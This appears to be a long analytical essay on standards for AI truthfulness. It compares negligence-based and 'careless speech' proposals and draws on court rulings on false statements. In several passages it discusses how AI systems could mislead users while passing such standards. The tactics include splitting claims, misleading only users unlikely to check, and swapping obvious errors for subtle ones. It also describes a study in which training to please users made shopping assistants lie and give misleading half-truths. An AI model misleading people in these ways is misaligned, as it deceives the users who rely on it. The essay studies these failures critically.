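Li and colleagues argue that stricter accuracy requirements do not necessarily reduce harm, because they can make people more willing to trust the misinformation that remains. In a hypothetical case, 200 of a system's 1,000 claims are false, but its wary users catch 99% of the errors and so believe two falsehoods. If only two claims were false but users had stopped checking, they would also believe two. The second group would still be better off overall, since it could use the other 998 claims without checking them. But the argument applies to any standard that reduces errors, so it isn't a reason to choose a more lenient one.

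Evans and colleagues reject punishing only falsehoods that do damage, although this could avoid judging either truth or belief. They argue that tracing a statement's effects through everything that happened afterwards would be slow and expensive. This approach would also miss people who never find out that a system deceived them. A customer who gets skin cancer twenty years later, for example, is unlikely to connect it with a system's false statement about a hat.

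### Judging the care taken

Evans and colleagues prefer a rule against negligent falsehoods. A statement breaks this rule if it was unacceptably likely to be false and AI systems of the day could have recognised this. The system's reasons for making the statement are irrelevant.

In the ground-truth process, which comes first, evaluators use everything known by the time they judge, including information that emerged after the system made its statement. Evans and colleagues want them to hear evidence from the developer and the AI system, and to publish detailed reasons in at least some cases. The evaluators ask whether the chance of falsehood was acceptable, given the context and how confidently the system made the statement. A claim that is 60% likely to be true could therefore fail if the system presented it as certain.

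The evaluators won't be able to settle every question. Evans and colleagues count a question as settled, roughly, if almost everyone who investigates it thoroughly reaches the same answer, whether that takes a few minutes or years of training. On that definition, a question can be settled even if the public disagrees loudly about it. On unsettled questions, such as the effect of minimum wages on jobs, Evans and colleagues penalise only overconfidence. A system could still be useful by reporting what surveys of economists found or by summarising the arguments, and evaluators could check those reports. The system might select its evidence unfairly, and Evans and colleagues rely on users to expose this by asking follow-up questions.

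If a statement fails this first stage, the evaluators judge whether it was negligent, starting with the information available when the system made it. This includes anything the system could easily have looked up and anything its developer or owner should have given it, such as the laboratory report in the hat shop. An owner who withheld the report would plausibly be as responsible as if the system had knowingly made a false claim. If a reputable outside source misled the system, the statement was not negligent, although the source may have been negligent if it was itself an AI system.

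Promises need separate treatment, because a system has some control over whether they come true. If a chatbot says it will remind a user about an appointment on Friday and then doesn't, Evans and colleagues would probably treat the promise as negligent, unless something unexpected made it much harder to keep.

The remaining question is whether an AI system with that information could have recognised the problem. Evans and colleagues suggest two ways to answer it. One is to put other AI systems, designed for similar purposes, in the same situation. The original claim was negligent if almost all of them would make significantly more truthful claims about the hats or admit that they don't know. This test doesn't require a numerical measure of accuracy, but it does require other systems to compare with, and a new or specialised market may have only one. It also fails if every hat seller has the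 same incentive to exaggerate, since the claim would then look normal. The evaluators could build their own hat-selling system, but they would have to do this for many markets and decide each time how much weight the system should give to sales.

The alternative is a benchmark made up of AI systems that judge claims and have no commercial purpose. The evaluators give each statement an accuracy score from 0 to 1. For a clear claim, this score is the probability that the claim is true. Developers then train a varied group of AI systems to predict these scores, using just enough computing resources to make the group a fair standard. A statement is negligent if the evaluators and the benchmark group both score it below a set threshold.

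The following table applies this test to the claim about the hats, with a threshold of 0.5. All the scores are invented.

| Evaluators' score | Benchmark systems' score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | Negligent: the claim is probably false, and AI systems could tell |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | Not negligent: the claim is probably false, but AI systems would have believed it |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Not negligent: AI systems would have doubted the claim, but it is probably true |

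In the second row, the customer has heard a false claim, but it passes the test because AI systems of the day, with the same information, would have judged it likely to be true. In the third row, the seller may have guessed and been lucky, but still passes because carelessness fails the test only when it results in a probable falsehood.

Whether a claim counts as negligent depends on the threshold as much as on the scores. If the threshold were 0.75 instead of 0.5, the claim in the second row would be negligent too. Evans and colleagues expect standards to rise over time, either because someone raises the threshold or because newer benchmark systems recognise more falsehoods. A claim that passes this year could therefore fail if a system repeats it in three years. But evaluators may find it hard to assign scores consistently. It is easier to agree which of two claims about a hat is more accurate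 than to agree that one of them deserves 0.4.

Neither test takes account of how capable the particular hat seller was. This may seem harsh on a small company with a cheap model, but Evans and colleagues fear that excusing falsehoods a system was too crude to recognise would encourage unscrupulous companies to deploy weak systems, or systems that merely seem weak. English law similarly holds learner drivers to the standard of a competent driver.

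Evans and colleagues also point out that a system needn't answer every question. It only has to recognise what it doesn't know, and it can then decline to answer or state its uncertainty. But that is itself an ability that weak systems may lack, which weakens this reply. A small developer might have to make its system cautious about nearly everything outside a narrow subject. That may be acceptable in a hat shop but a serious drawback for a free general-purpose chatbot.

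### How much worse is a flat falsehood?

So far the test gives only a yes or a no. To compare whole systems, evaluators need to know how bad each falsehood was, and Evans and colleagues suggest the formula mentioned earlier:

severity = (1 − accuracy)^a

When a = 3, a half-truth with an accuracy of 0.5 has a severity of 0.125 and a flat falsehood has a severity of 1, so one flat falsehood counts as much as eight such half-truths.

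Suppose one chatbot makes eight such half-truths in 1,000 claims, another makes one flat falsehood in 1,000, and all their other claims are accurate. On a plain average (a = 1), the first has a total severity of 4 and the second a total of 1, so the second looks four times better. When a = 3 they tie, and for any larger a the second looks worse. A high a fits the view of Evans and colleagues that sanctions should rise sharply with the severity of a falsehood. But they don't derive a particular value, and it is hard to see how anyone could derive one from facts about language or AI, because the choice is a judgement about how many half-truths are as bad as one flat falsehood.

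The formula also measures only how far a claim is from the truth, so a chatbot that gets the colour of a hat completely wrong scores the same as one that gets the dose of a medicine completely wrong. A standard for medical chatbots could set a higher threshold, and Evans and colleagues expect standards to vary between domains. Within a domain, though, the formula does not account for the consequences of an error.

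### Careless speech

Wachter and colleagues describe a careless speaker as one who hasn't taken sufficient precautions or shown due regard for truth, which makes the duty they propose sound like a rule against negligence. But their formal definition of careless speech includes no test of precautions. It has one condition about how an answer appears and another about what is wrong with it.

The first condition is that the answer responds to a factual prompt and comes across as authoritative or factually correct. An answer comes across this way if an average user would reasonably take it as truthful, even if the system doesn't claim to be an authority. Users will usually do so if the answer makes factual claims without any sign of doubt. A factual prompt can be informal. Wachter and colleagues include a question about the best way to cook a steak, because a good answer would draw on real cooking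 techniques.

The second condition is that the answer has at least one of seven defects:

- It contains factual errors or inventions.
- It relies mainly on one viewpoint or school of thought.
- It is correct but leaves out vital context.
- It gives no sign of uncertainty where one is needed.
- It cites no sources.
- Its references are not based on the texts they name.
- It summarises its sources inaccurately.

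One of their examples dates from December 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot was asked why the former British prime minister Boris Johnson had been indicted. Johnson had never been indicted, but the chatbot invented a scandal and linked to a real Financial Times article, apparently after mixing up facts about Johnson and Donald Trump. Evans and colleagues would very probably call this negligent too. The two proposals differ on answers that contain no falsehood. If the hat seller said only "these hats block UVB", the claim would be true, so it could not be a negligent falsehood. It could still be careless speech, because a customer who wants protection from the sun needs to know whether the hats block the rest of the ultraviolet light.

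The two proposals also differ on errors that no current system could avoid. Evans and colleagues don't count such errors as negligent. Wachter and colleagues think language models inevitably produce careless speech because of how they work, but want providers to minimise it anyway. Their duty applies to the provider's choices about design, training and sources, whereas the negligence test starts from a single statement. The duty could therefore require a provider to improve a system that was already as accurate as any of its rivals. Unlike a threshold of 0.5, though, a duty to "minimise" doesn't specify when a provider has done enough.

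Some of the proposal's pessimism is based on the chatbots of 2023 and early 2024. Wachter and colleagues wrote that answers rarely included signs of confidence and that many models could not cite real sources. Systems that search the web have since become common, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus reports fewer hallucinations. This weakens the claim that careless speech is inevitable, although a chatbot that cites genuine articles can still select only those that support one side.

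The two proposals also use "ground truth" in different ways. For Evans and colleagues, the ground-truth process produces a verdict on a claim. Wachter and colleagues want providers to align their models with ground truth, but they deny that any single public or private body should decide what it is. They take a procedural account of truth from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which concerns how people establish claims in discussions where nobody coerces or deceives anyone and everyone may object. The duty would therefore require providers to draw on a range of representative sources, report publicly on how they align their models, and involve local people on contentious topics.

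This protects against an official list of truths, but it makes individual disputes harder to resolve. A provider could consult widely, publish its methods and use excellent sources, and its chatbot could still give the wrong year for the Fair Labor Standards Act. Someone has to compare that answer with the correct year, 1938, to call it inaccurate. A procedural duty on providers therefore also needs a way to judge statements, at least for the first of the seven defects.

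### How objective would each rule be?

The designs perform differently on each of the three senses of "objective" distinguished earlier: factual objectivity, reproducible verdicts, and fault measured by what a competent speaker should have known.

| Rule against | Does a fact settle whether there was a breach? | Would independent judges agree? | What kind of fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty | Only if the system has beliefs | Only with an agreed method for identifying beliefs | Subjective |
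| All falsehoods | Yes, for claims with a definite truth value | As far as the ground-truth process is consistent | None needed |
| Negligent falsehoods | Partly, since people choose the threshold and the benchmark | Probably on the benchmark's score, less certainly on the evaluators' | Objective |
| Careless speech | For some defects, such as an invented reference | Not always | None needed for a single answer |

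An honesty rule deliberately makes fault depend on what the system believes, but auditors could still reproduce its verdicts. If everyone adopted the consistency checks in *Position*, two auditors who ran the same prompts on the same model should get similar results. However, they would be agreeing about the model's probabilities, which may not reflect what it believes.

Wachter and colleagues say that careless speech is not an objective concept and that observers can justifiably disagree about whether an answer counts as careless speech. This is less of a problem for a duty on providers than it would be for a filter, because a regulator could find that a company had ignored the problem without settling every borderline answer. Some parts of the definition are also more objective than others. Two people checking whether a cited article exists will nearly always agree, but they may not agree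 on whether an answer about ethics gives enough space to non-Western philosophy.

The negligence test does best on the third sense, because it compares a system with its contemporaries regardless of what the system believed. The benchmark could also make part of the verdict highly reproducible, since the same models with the same settings and information should score a claim almost identically every time. But a benchmark can be consistently wrong, and if its models tend to make the same mistakes, it will excuse the falsehoods that AI systems tell most often.

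### What if the benchmark shares the error?

There is good evidence that AI systems make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models' answers to multiple-choice questions both got wrong. In one set of tests, each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. Models generally agreed much more often than chance, and two closely related models from Meta agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between models of similar size. It was also higher between more accurate models, so limiting the benchmark to the best systems may not fix it.

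*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the vote failed even though some model had chosen the correct answer.

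Evans and colleagues could reply that this is how a test of negligence ought to work. If nearly every AI system would have believed a claim about Colombian law, it seems unfair to single out the one that made it. I think that reply succeeds where no system could have known better, but it is less convincing for the 14%, because their definition depends on whether recognising the falsehood was feasible, and some model did give the right answer. However, with 15 models and a handful of options, some correct answers will be lucky guesses, and nobody could have known in advance which model to trust. The fairest standard for these questions is probably somewhere between the majority answer and the best answer that any model gave, such as a benchmark based on the strongest single model. The Colombian study recommends better individual models, or models that consult sources, over a consensus.

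Multiple-choice tests can also create patterns that have little to do with shared beliefs. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as one would expect if the questions required the same knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for particular answer letters. When Ali reordered the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question, and it depended on one small model. Ali studied which questions go wrong together, not whether models choose the same wrong answer, so this doesn't explain away the Colombian result. But it is a reason to shuffle the options before treating agreement as evidence of a shared misconception.

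Evans and colleagues want the benchmark systems to represent a wide variety of methods, and the benchmark's designers could measure whether they do. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer a question five times, which gives 25 pairings of answers for any two models. Among the pairings with at least one wrong answer, the score is the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer.

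Suppose one model gives the wrong answer C four times and the right answer once, while another gives C three times, the wrong answer D once and the right answer once. They share a wrong answer in 4 × 3 = 12 of the 25 pairings. Excluding the one pairing in which both are right leaves 24, so the score is 12/24 = 0.5. A designer who found similar scores across many questions would have reason to replace one of the models, but the replacement might not help much if all the available models learned from the same web pages.

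Shared errors in the benchmark can lead to a falsehood being excused, but they can't by themselves put a system at fault for a true statement, because the evaluators must also score the statement below the threshold. That protection depends on the evaluators making different mistakes from the benchmark. Suppose the evaluators wrongly give a low score to 5% of true claims and the benchmark to 10%. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 0.5% of true claims. If the benchmark makes every mistake the evaluators make, the figure rises to 5%. Evaluators who used similar AI systems for their research would push the figure towards 5%, and Evans and colleagues suggest that AI might automate large parts of the ground-truth process.

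## What does a rule against false statements fail to catch?

A customer who hears the true claim "these hats block UVB" may still believe that her hat stops nearly all ultraviolet light, because she assumes the answer is relevant and complete. The philosopher Paul Grice called such conclusions implicatures. A speaker conveys them without stating them, and listeners infer them by assuming that the speaker is trying to help. The shop could add "but not UVA" without contradicting itself, so a checker who compares its original words with the laboratory report will find nothing wrong.

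Selective emphasis can also mislead even when every sentence is true. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that mentions an investment fund's strong past returns but omits its high risks. Every answer leaves most things out, though, so omission alone can't be an offence. The labelling rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) exempts a model that shortens an answer, protects private information or openly declines to disclose something. It counts withholding as deceptive only if the evidence supports an attempt to create or preserve a materially false impression. That distinction is sensible, but applying it requires judging what the system was attempting, which a negligence test is meant to avoid.

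Listeners also draw conclusions from a speaker's choice to mention something. If a chatbot recommends one hotel from a list and adds that its fire alarms work, the user may worry that the alarms in the other hotels don't.

### Kittens and slippers

A critic of the proposal by Evans and colleagues invented two simple cases involving this last kind of inference. In the first, a user believes that a system will output "Everything is fine" in normal times and "Kittens are cute" if someone has launched nuclear missiles. The system knows that nobody has launched any, but it outputs "Kittens are cute".

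Suppose an AI says that kittens are cute, and the user takes this as a warning of nuclear war when no missiles have been launched. Checking the claim about kittens won't show a judge why the user is afraid. The judge will either pass the statement as true or exempt it as an opinion, on the grounds that cuteness is a matter of taste. The verdict would be the same if missiles were in the air and the warning were accurate.

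This case is easy to fix by translating the signal into "there has been a launch" and judging that statement instead. This works because the code has only two entries and everyone involved knows what they mean.

In the second case, an AI system describes a real person, Steve, as the kind of guy who would wear slippers to a baseball game. A checker might be able to find out whether he would. But the description also leads the listener to revise her guesses about whether Steve is relaxed, eccentric, punctual or good with clients, making some more accurate and others less. A rule against worsening any guess would prohibit almost every description of a person, but a rule that only required most guesses to improve would let a system mislead her about the one that mattered.

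Suppose the remark makes nine of her guesses about Steve more accurate and one, about whether he is reliable, less accurate. The remark is a good description if she wants company at a baseball game, but a bad one if she is hiring an accountant. Before calling it misleading, a judge has to decide which of her beliefs matter most, which the facts about Steve don't settle.

Evans and colleagues knew about this gap. They distinguish narrow truthfulness, which means not making false explicit claims, from broad truthfulness, which would also rule out misleading people by other means. They chose the narrow standard because people can specify it. The critic replies that we really care only about a statement's effect on the listener, so a standard that ignores the effect may not protect anyone. The slippers example shows both that the narrow standard misses something important and that the broad one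 would be hard to write.

### Convincing the judges

The critic doubts that even a narrow standard would measure truth. Judges can only report whether a claim survived their own investigation, and the critic calls a system that does well on this test "credible". A developer who needs a certificate will train its system to satisfy the judges, and telling the truth may not be the easiest way to do that. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people start aiming at it.

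Being right about a date differs little from satisfying a competent judge, but the difference grows when the judges are wrong. The critic imagines a falsehood that 95% of people believe and find horrible to doubt. A company whose system correctly denied it would face a public outcry and would probably give in. The system could then affirm the falsehood and contradict itself whenever a related question came up, or stay consistent by telling further falsehoods to support the first.

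Every examination has some version of this weakness, and few people think medical licensing exams are useless because of it. But a developer with a model that imitated the judges could put a system through much the same test a million times, which no medical student can do. The critic suggests calling certified systems "credible" instead of "truthful", hoping users would trust them less blindly, but concedes that only evidence could show whether the label makes a difference.

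### What a system might do instead

A system that profits from misleading people still has an incentive to mislead them after a rule removes one method. The critic compares this to playing chess against a program forbidden to give checkmate with its queen. An ordinary player would still lose, but in a different way. Even a rule that eliminated 95% of a system's misleading strategies might achieve little if the system used the other 5% more often.

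One such strategy is to divide a false claim into parts. Suppose that a statement fails if its chance of being true is below 0.5, and that a seller wants a customer to believe four independent things, each 80% likely. Stated together, they have a probability of

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41,

which fails. Stated one at a time, each passes. The critic adds that three different AI systems could supply one part each to someone who already believed the fourth, and no single system would have said anything negligent.

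Penalties that rise with the size of an error can also encourage developers to trade obvious errors for ones people don't notice. The critic compares two false claims about the population of the United States, that it is 370 million and that it is three billion. The second is much further from the truth, but fewer people would believe it. Suppose a large, obvious error and a small, plausible one are equally common and do the same expected harm, but the large one carries four times the penalty. If a developer can halve the rate of either only by doubling the rate of the other, halving the large errors lowers the total penalty by a fifth but raises the expected harm by a quarter.

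| | Large errors per 10,000 answers | Small errors per 10,000 answers | Total penalty | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Rates that minimise the penalty | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |

The developer reduces its penalties by a fifth and does 25% more harm. The critic doesn't expect anyone to meet exactly these conditions, but the example shows how a system can score better without misleading fewer people.

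Users who hear that certified systems don't state falsehoods may also become less wary of emotional appeals, suggestive stories and carefully chosen facts, all of which the rule still allows. Without the rule, blatant lies might have taught them to be careful.

The critic wants this possibility ruled out but does not claim that it is likely, and also sees a counterargument. If subtle methods work better than lies, capable systems would use them anyway, so the rule would do little good but also little harm. The rule would also push a system towards subtler methods only if the system had an incentive to mislead. A chatbot that misremembers the date of an act has no such incentive, so it would not try to mislead in another way if a filter corrected the date. The critic accepts that the case for a standard is clearest in the very short term, when most falsehoods are accidents of this kind.

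### Misleading modesty

Evans and colleagues would allow hedged statements on questions that evaluators can't settle. One reader objected that people often disagree about whether a question is controversial, so they will also disagree about when a system should hedge.

Hedging can itself mislead. If a system with an excellent record in economics says it has no idea whether a policy works, when the consensus is that it does, listeners may reasonably infer that the consensus is weak. If the system in fact thinks the policy probably works, it has misled them. Silence can also mislead when listeners expect the system to mention anything important. Listeners also adjust for a speaker's habits. If a system is right 80% of the time when it claims "very low confidence", its regular users will learn to read that phrase as 80% confidence.

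A scoring rule can catch some of this. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a system that is 90% sure has an expected score of 0.09 if it says 90% and 0.25 if it says 50%. Understating its confidence therefore worsens its expected score, as overstating it does. But nobody can compute the score without knowing the answers, and the proposal allows unlimited modesty on the questions that nobody knows how to settle.

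The critic also expects many people to read AI answers through programs that shorten them and remove the caveats. A judge could then approve a carefully hedged answer that most of its readers saw as an unqualified claim.

### Asking the system whether it misled you

Evans and colleagues respond to much of this with what they call truthfulness amplification. A user who doubts an answer can ask a follow-up question, such as whether a trusted third party would judge it misleading. The system's reply is an explicit claim, so the narrow standard covers it.

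In the hat shop, the customer hears that the hats block UVB and asks whether an independent auditor would call that answer misleading. If the system says yes, she learns that something is missing and can ask what it is. To keep misleading her, the system would have to say no, which would be a false claim that evaluators can check and penalise. In the nuclear case, the user could ask whether anything in the last two minutes had misled her about the chance of a launch.

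Follow-up questions work best during certification, when specialists can put thousands of them to a system before its release and fail it if it gives false replies. They could also deter misleading answers after release, even if few customers asked them. For example, if each misleading answer earns a shop £2 and one customer in fifty asks the question that exposes it, any penalty above £100 would make misleading people unprofitable on average.

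That calculation assumes that the system can't tell which customers will ask. The critic points out that a system with a detailed picture of its user may be able to predict this, and can then mislead only the people who never check. If the chance of exposure among those people is one in 5,000, the penalty has to exceed £10,000. Yet a system needs the same kind of picture to avoid misleading its user. Without it, the system can't know what she will infer, and a standard can't fairly require it to.

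One could reply that software could ask the question automatically after a random sample of answers. The customer wouldn't need to ask, and the system couldn't use a detailed picture of the customer to predict when the question would come. This would weaken the critic's argument considerably in simple cases such as the hats, where everyone knows that the customer wants protection from the sun. It would help less with Steve, because the software would have to ask specifically about his reliability, and the listener may not realise that her opinion of it has changed. If the software asked only whether the description was misleading, the third party would have to decide which of the listener's beliefs mattered. The critic doesn't think that amplification can close the gap between narrow and broad truthfulness, but Evans and colleagues don't claim that it closes the gap entirely.

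### What happened when a model learned to please shoppers

Liang and colleagues provide some evidence about how often models mislead people in these ways. They borrow Frankfurt's idea of bullshit as indifference to truth and use an AI model, o3-mini, to label answers for four forms of it: empty rhetoric, true but misleading statements (which they call paltering), vague "weasel words" such as "many experts say", and confident claims without evidence.

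Their main experiment used 1,200 scenarios in an online shop where the assistant had information about the products and the customer could see only the prices. They tested two small language models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Here the training rewarded immediate user satisfaction. They also wrote 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of assistant, such as car sellers and financial advisers.

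One shopper insisted on a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Before the training, the assistant correctly named the two models that had one and said the cheaper cost $302. Afterwards, it recommended a third model, at $268, as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", although its data did not specify that model's filter type. It praised this model for having a cord and no bag, but never mentioned that the $302 model definitely had a HEPA filter. It also called the $268 model popular, which nothing in its data supported. A check for false statements might have flagged the claim about popularity, but the shopper would still not have known which models had a HEPA filter.

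The table gives the overall results. The harm figures are regression estimates of how much worse (negative) or better (positive) the shoppers' decisions were when an answer contained each form, with the other three held fixed.

| Form | Reported rise in frequency after training | Effect on shoppers, before training | Effect on shoppers, after training | Agreement among people (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
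| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Misleading truths | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | −0.15 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 | 0.18 |

After training, misleading truths were more harmful than unverified claims, and their frequency had risen by about as much. This suggests that a standard limited to explicit falsehoods could miss much of the harm. The rises were much smaller outside the shop. Misleading truths increased by 7.9% in the scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant and by 4.1% on political questions.

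The training also produced many plain falsehoods. When the data showed that the cheapest product lacked the feature a shopper wanted, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the data didn't specify the feature, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. A filter with access to the product data could have caught the first kind of claim and flagged the second as unsupported. The experiment shows that rewarding satisfaction can increase both lies and misleading truths. It doesn't show that penalising lies leads a model to use misleading truths instead, because nobody penalised lies.

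Liang and colleagues also tested whether the model had become confused about the products or had stopped reporting what it believed. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement and whether it claims the statement is true. A score near 1 means the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs. A score near 0 means its claims closely follow its beliefs or reliably reverse them, so a consistent liar would also score near 0. The index rose by 0.285 after training, which suggests that the model had become less inclined to report its beliefs. The index infers those beliefs from the probability of a single word, which Liang and colleagues acknowledge may not capture all of the model's uncertainty.

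Other models became more misleading when their instructions changed. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason before answering increased its misleading truths by 11.5%, and making it serve both a user and a company with conflicting interests increased them by 9.7%. On political questions, weasel words were the most common form in all five models tested, appearing in 36% to 83% of answers to prompts about political opinions. Some of these may have been hedges that a negligence standard would encourage, since it is reasonable to say "many people disagree" about an unsettled question. The regression found no significant harm from weasel words after training.

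All of these models except o3-mini date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may be quite different today. Disagreement about what is misleading is less likely to go away as models improve. Liang and colleagues recruited 1,200 people to judge 30 answers, with ten people for each combination of answer and form. Their agreement, measured by alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), ranged from 0.03 to 0.18. The AI judge matched the majority on misleading truths 70% of the time. In the easy cases, where at least 80% of people agreed, it matched the majority on every form. In a second study, 300 people read the judge's reasoning first and accepted 92% of its verdicts on misleading truths, though Liang and colleagues warn that the reasoning probably influenced them.

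These results pose a problem for truthfulness amplification. If ten people can't agree on whether an answer is misleading, a system's statement that "an auditor would not call this misleading" is often not clearly false. However, the participants were members of the public who took about five minutes and read only the user's questions and the assistant's answers. They couldn't see what information the assistant had but left out, and in cases like the vacuum cleaner, that omission is what makes a true statement misleading. An auditor with the product data would have found this much easier to judge.

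## How do courts and statutes decide that a statement is false?

Judges in the English legal tradition have ruled on false statements since the sixteenth century without first agreeing on what truth is. They can do this partly because they rule on very few statements. Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputations, but only if the statements are about them. Both sides bring evidence, and if it is inconclusive, the burden of proof determines who wins. A falsehood standard for AI would have to cover far more statements, but its designers could copy some of the ways lawyers have narrowed the question.

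### "Provable as false"

In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a statement on a matter of public concern must be "provable as false" before a media company can be liable for it. The case began with a brawl at an Ohio high school wrestling match in 1974. The state's athletic association punished the home team, but a court overturned the punishment. A local sports columnist then wrote that everyone at the match knew the coach, Michael Milkovich, had lied under oath, and Milkovich sued.

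The perjury accusation met this requirement because jurors could compare what Milkovich told the association with what he later told the court. The justices contrasted it with a statement nobody could prove false, the opinion that a mayor shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin. In the sample answer about the minimum wage, the date of the act would meet the requirement, but the sentence about what a rich country ought to pay would not.

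When no one can prove whether a statement is true or false, the burden of proof decides the case. An earlier ruling summarised in the Milkovich judgment requires people who sue the media over matters of public concern to prove that the statement was false. The justices accepted that this protects some false statements, because they thought the opposite rule would deter true ones. Under the older common law, judges presumed that a defamatory statement was false, and the speaker had to prove it true. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the speaker therefore wins under the first rule and loses under the common-law rule. Designers of a falsehood filter face the same choice when they decide how it should treat claims it can neither confirm nor refute.

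The history of the case also shows that judges can agree that an accusation of perjury is verifiable but disagree about whether readers would take it as fact. In 1984 the Ohio Supreme Court held that the column stated facts. Two years later, when a school superintendent sued over the same column, the court held that it was opinion. It considered the words used, whether anyone could verify them, the rest of the column and the kind of publication. The words and their verifiability suggested fact, but the court gave more weight to the column's tone and its place on the sports page, where readers expect exaggeration.

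### Close enough to the truth

Even a provable error may be too small to count as a falsehood in law. The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued the journalist Janet Malcolm over a *New Yorker* profile containing quotations that were not on her tapes of their interviews. He argued that a quotation is false if the writer knowingly changes anything beyond grammar or syntax. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test and held that changing a speaker's words amounts to knowing falsehood only if the change materially alters their meaning.

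The justices based this on a general principle of libel law called substantial truth, under which a statement is false only if it would affect the reader's mind differently from the truth. Suppose a chatbot says that a councillor was convicted of fraud in 2011, when he was convicted in 2012. Readers would think no better of him if they knew the right year, so the wrong year doesn't make the statement false. But they would think better of him if they learned that his only conviction was for speeding.

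In one closer case, a Detroit newspaper quoted a politician as saying "I hate the race" about white people, when he had said "I don't like the race". According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, a Michigan appeals court thought the two statements were close enough. Another court could reasonably have found that "hate" made him sound considerably worse.

Under a substantial truth standard, a filter would not flag every rounded number or misplaced comma. But in defamation, which details matter depends on the damage to someone's reputation, and most chatbot answers damage nobody's reputation. A general standard would need another basis for deciding which errors are material, such as the purpose of the user's question. For example, the date of the Fair Labor Standards Act is essential in a history exam but nearly irrelevant to a worker who wants to know today's minimum wage.

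The principle can also apply to statements that are accurate word for word. Masson objected to a passage in which a colleague urges him to keep quiet because it is "the honorable thing", and he replies that the colleague "had the wrong man". On the tape, Masson makes the remark only after the colleague goes on to suggest that he might get his job back if he stays silent. Malcolm's version makes him seem to be rejecting an appeal to honour. The justices observed that an exact quotation can distort a speaker's meaning when taken out of context. A rule that compares the reader's impression with the truth therefore covers some of the misleading truths that Evans and colleagues excluded from their narrow standard.

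Judging a statement by the impression it gives requires someone to decide what that impression is. Courts imagine a reasonable reader, who understands exaggeration and pays attention to context. In an earlier case, a newspaper reported that people had called a property developer's negotiating position "blackmail", and the justices ruled that even a careless reader would not think the developer had committed a crime. Malcolm's readers, by contrast, had good reason to take her quotations literally, because the *New Yorker* had a reputation for accuracy and nothing in the article suggested that she had reconstructed them.

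### Opinions that imply facts

Milkovich's opponents argued that the Constitution protected the column because it was opinion. The justices replied that adding "I think" doesn't protect a speaker, because "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that the speaker knows facts showing that Jones lied, and can damage Jones as much as the plain accusation would.

Wording a claim as an opinion can protect a company that sells shares. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), a pharmacy company had told investors "we believe" its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking illegal payments from drug manufacturers. The relevant statute makes companies liable for untrue statements of fact, whether or not they meant to deceive. But the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely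 because it turns out to be wrong.

One example is a chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor launched a sharper television last month, her statement is false even if she hasn't heard about it. If she instead says "I believe" they have the highest resolution, and she does believe it, her statement is true.

She could still be liable in other ways. Her statement would be false if she knew that her televisions had only the second-highest resolution, or if she added an untrue fact, for instance that a patented technology explained the resolution. An opinion can also mislead by omission if it implies that the speaker has looked into the matter when she hasn't. Whether it misleads depends on what a reasonable investor would infer. Such an investor doesn't expect every known fact to support the company's opinion, so omitting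 one contrary fact isn't automatically misleading.

The two judgments differ because they protect different people. An investor who reads "we believe" can allow for the chance that the company is wrong, but a reader's caution does little for Jones if people stop trusting him. A standard for AI could make the same distinction. A user who reads "I think this restaurant is open on Mondays" knows to check, but "I think your neighbour has a conviction for theft" still harms the neighbour, who isn't there to correct it.

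According to a footnote in the Milkovich judgment, "I think Jones lied" can be false either because Jones did not lie or because the speaker does not really think he did. In the vocabulary of Evans and colleagues, the first is a failure of truthfulness and the second a failure of honesty. Defamation cases normally depend on the first, whereas under the Omnicare judgment a pure opinion is judged by whether the speaker sincerely holds it. Sincerity is hard to establish for a chatbot if nobody knows whether it has beliefs. It is much easier to establish whether the chatbot looked anything up before saying "I think", because its developer can keep a record.

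### Evidence instead of proof

American advertising law relies heavily on that kind of record. In 1972 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considered Pfizer's advertisements for a sunburn treatment that supposedly anaesthetised the nerves in the skin. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law journal article about the ruling, explains that the commission warned advertisers not to make claims without a "reasonable basis". An unsupported claim would break the law even if it was true.

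How much evidence an advertiser needs depends partly on the advertisement. The FTC later explained in a policy statement that if an advertisement suggests a particular kind of support, the company must have that kind of support. "Clinical trials show" therefore requires clinical trials. If an advertisement suggests nothing specific, the commission assumes that consumers expect a reasonable basis. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, six factors determine what is reasonable:

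- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the benefits of a truthful claim
- how easy it is to obtain the evidence
- the consequences of a false claim
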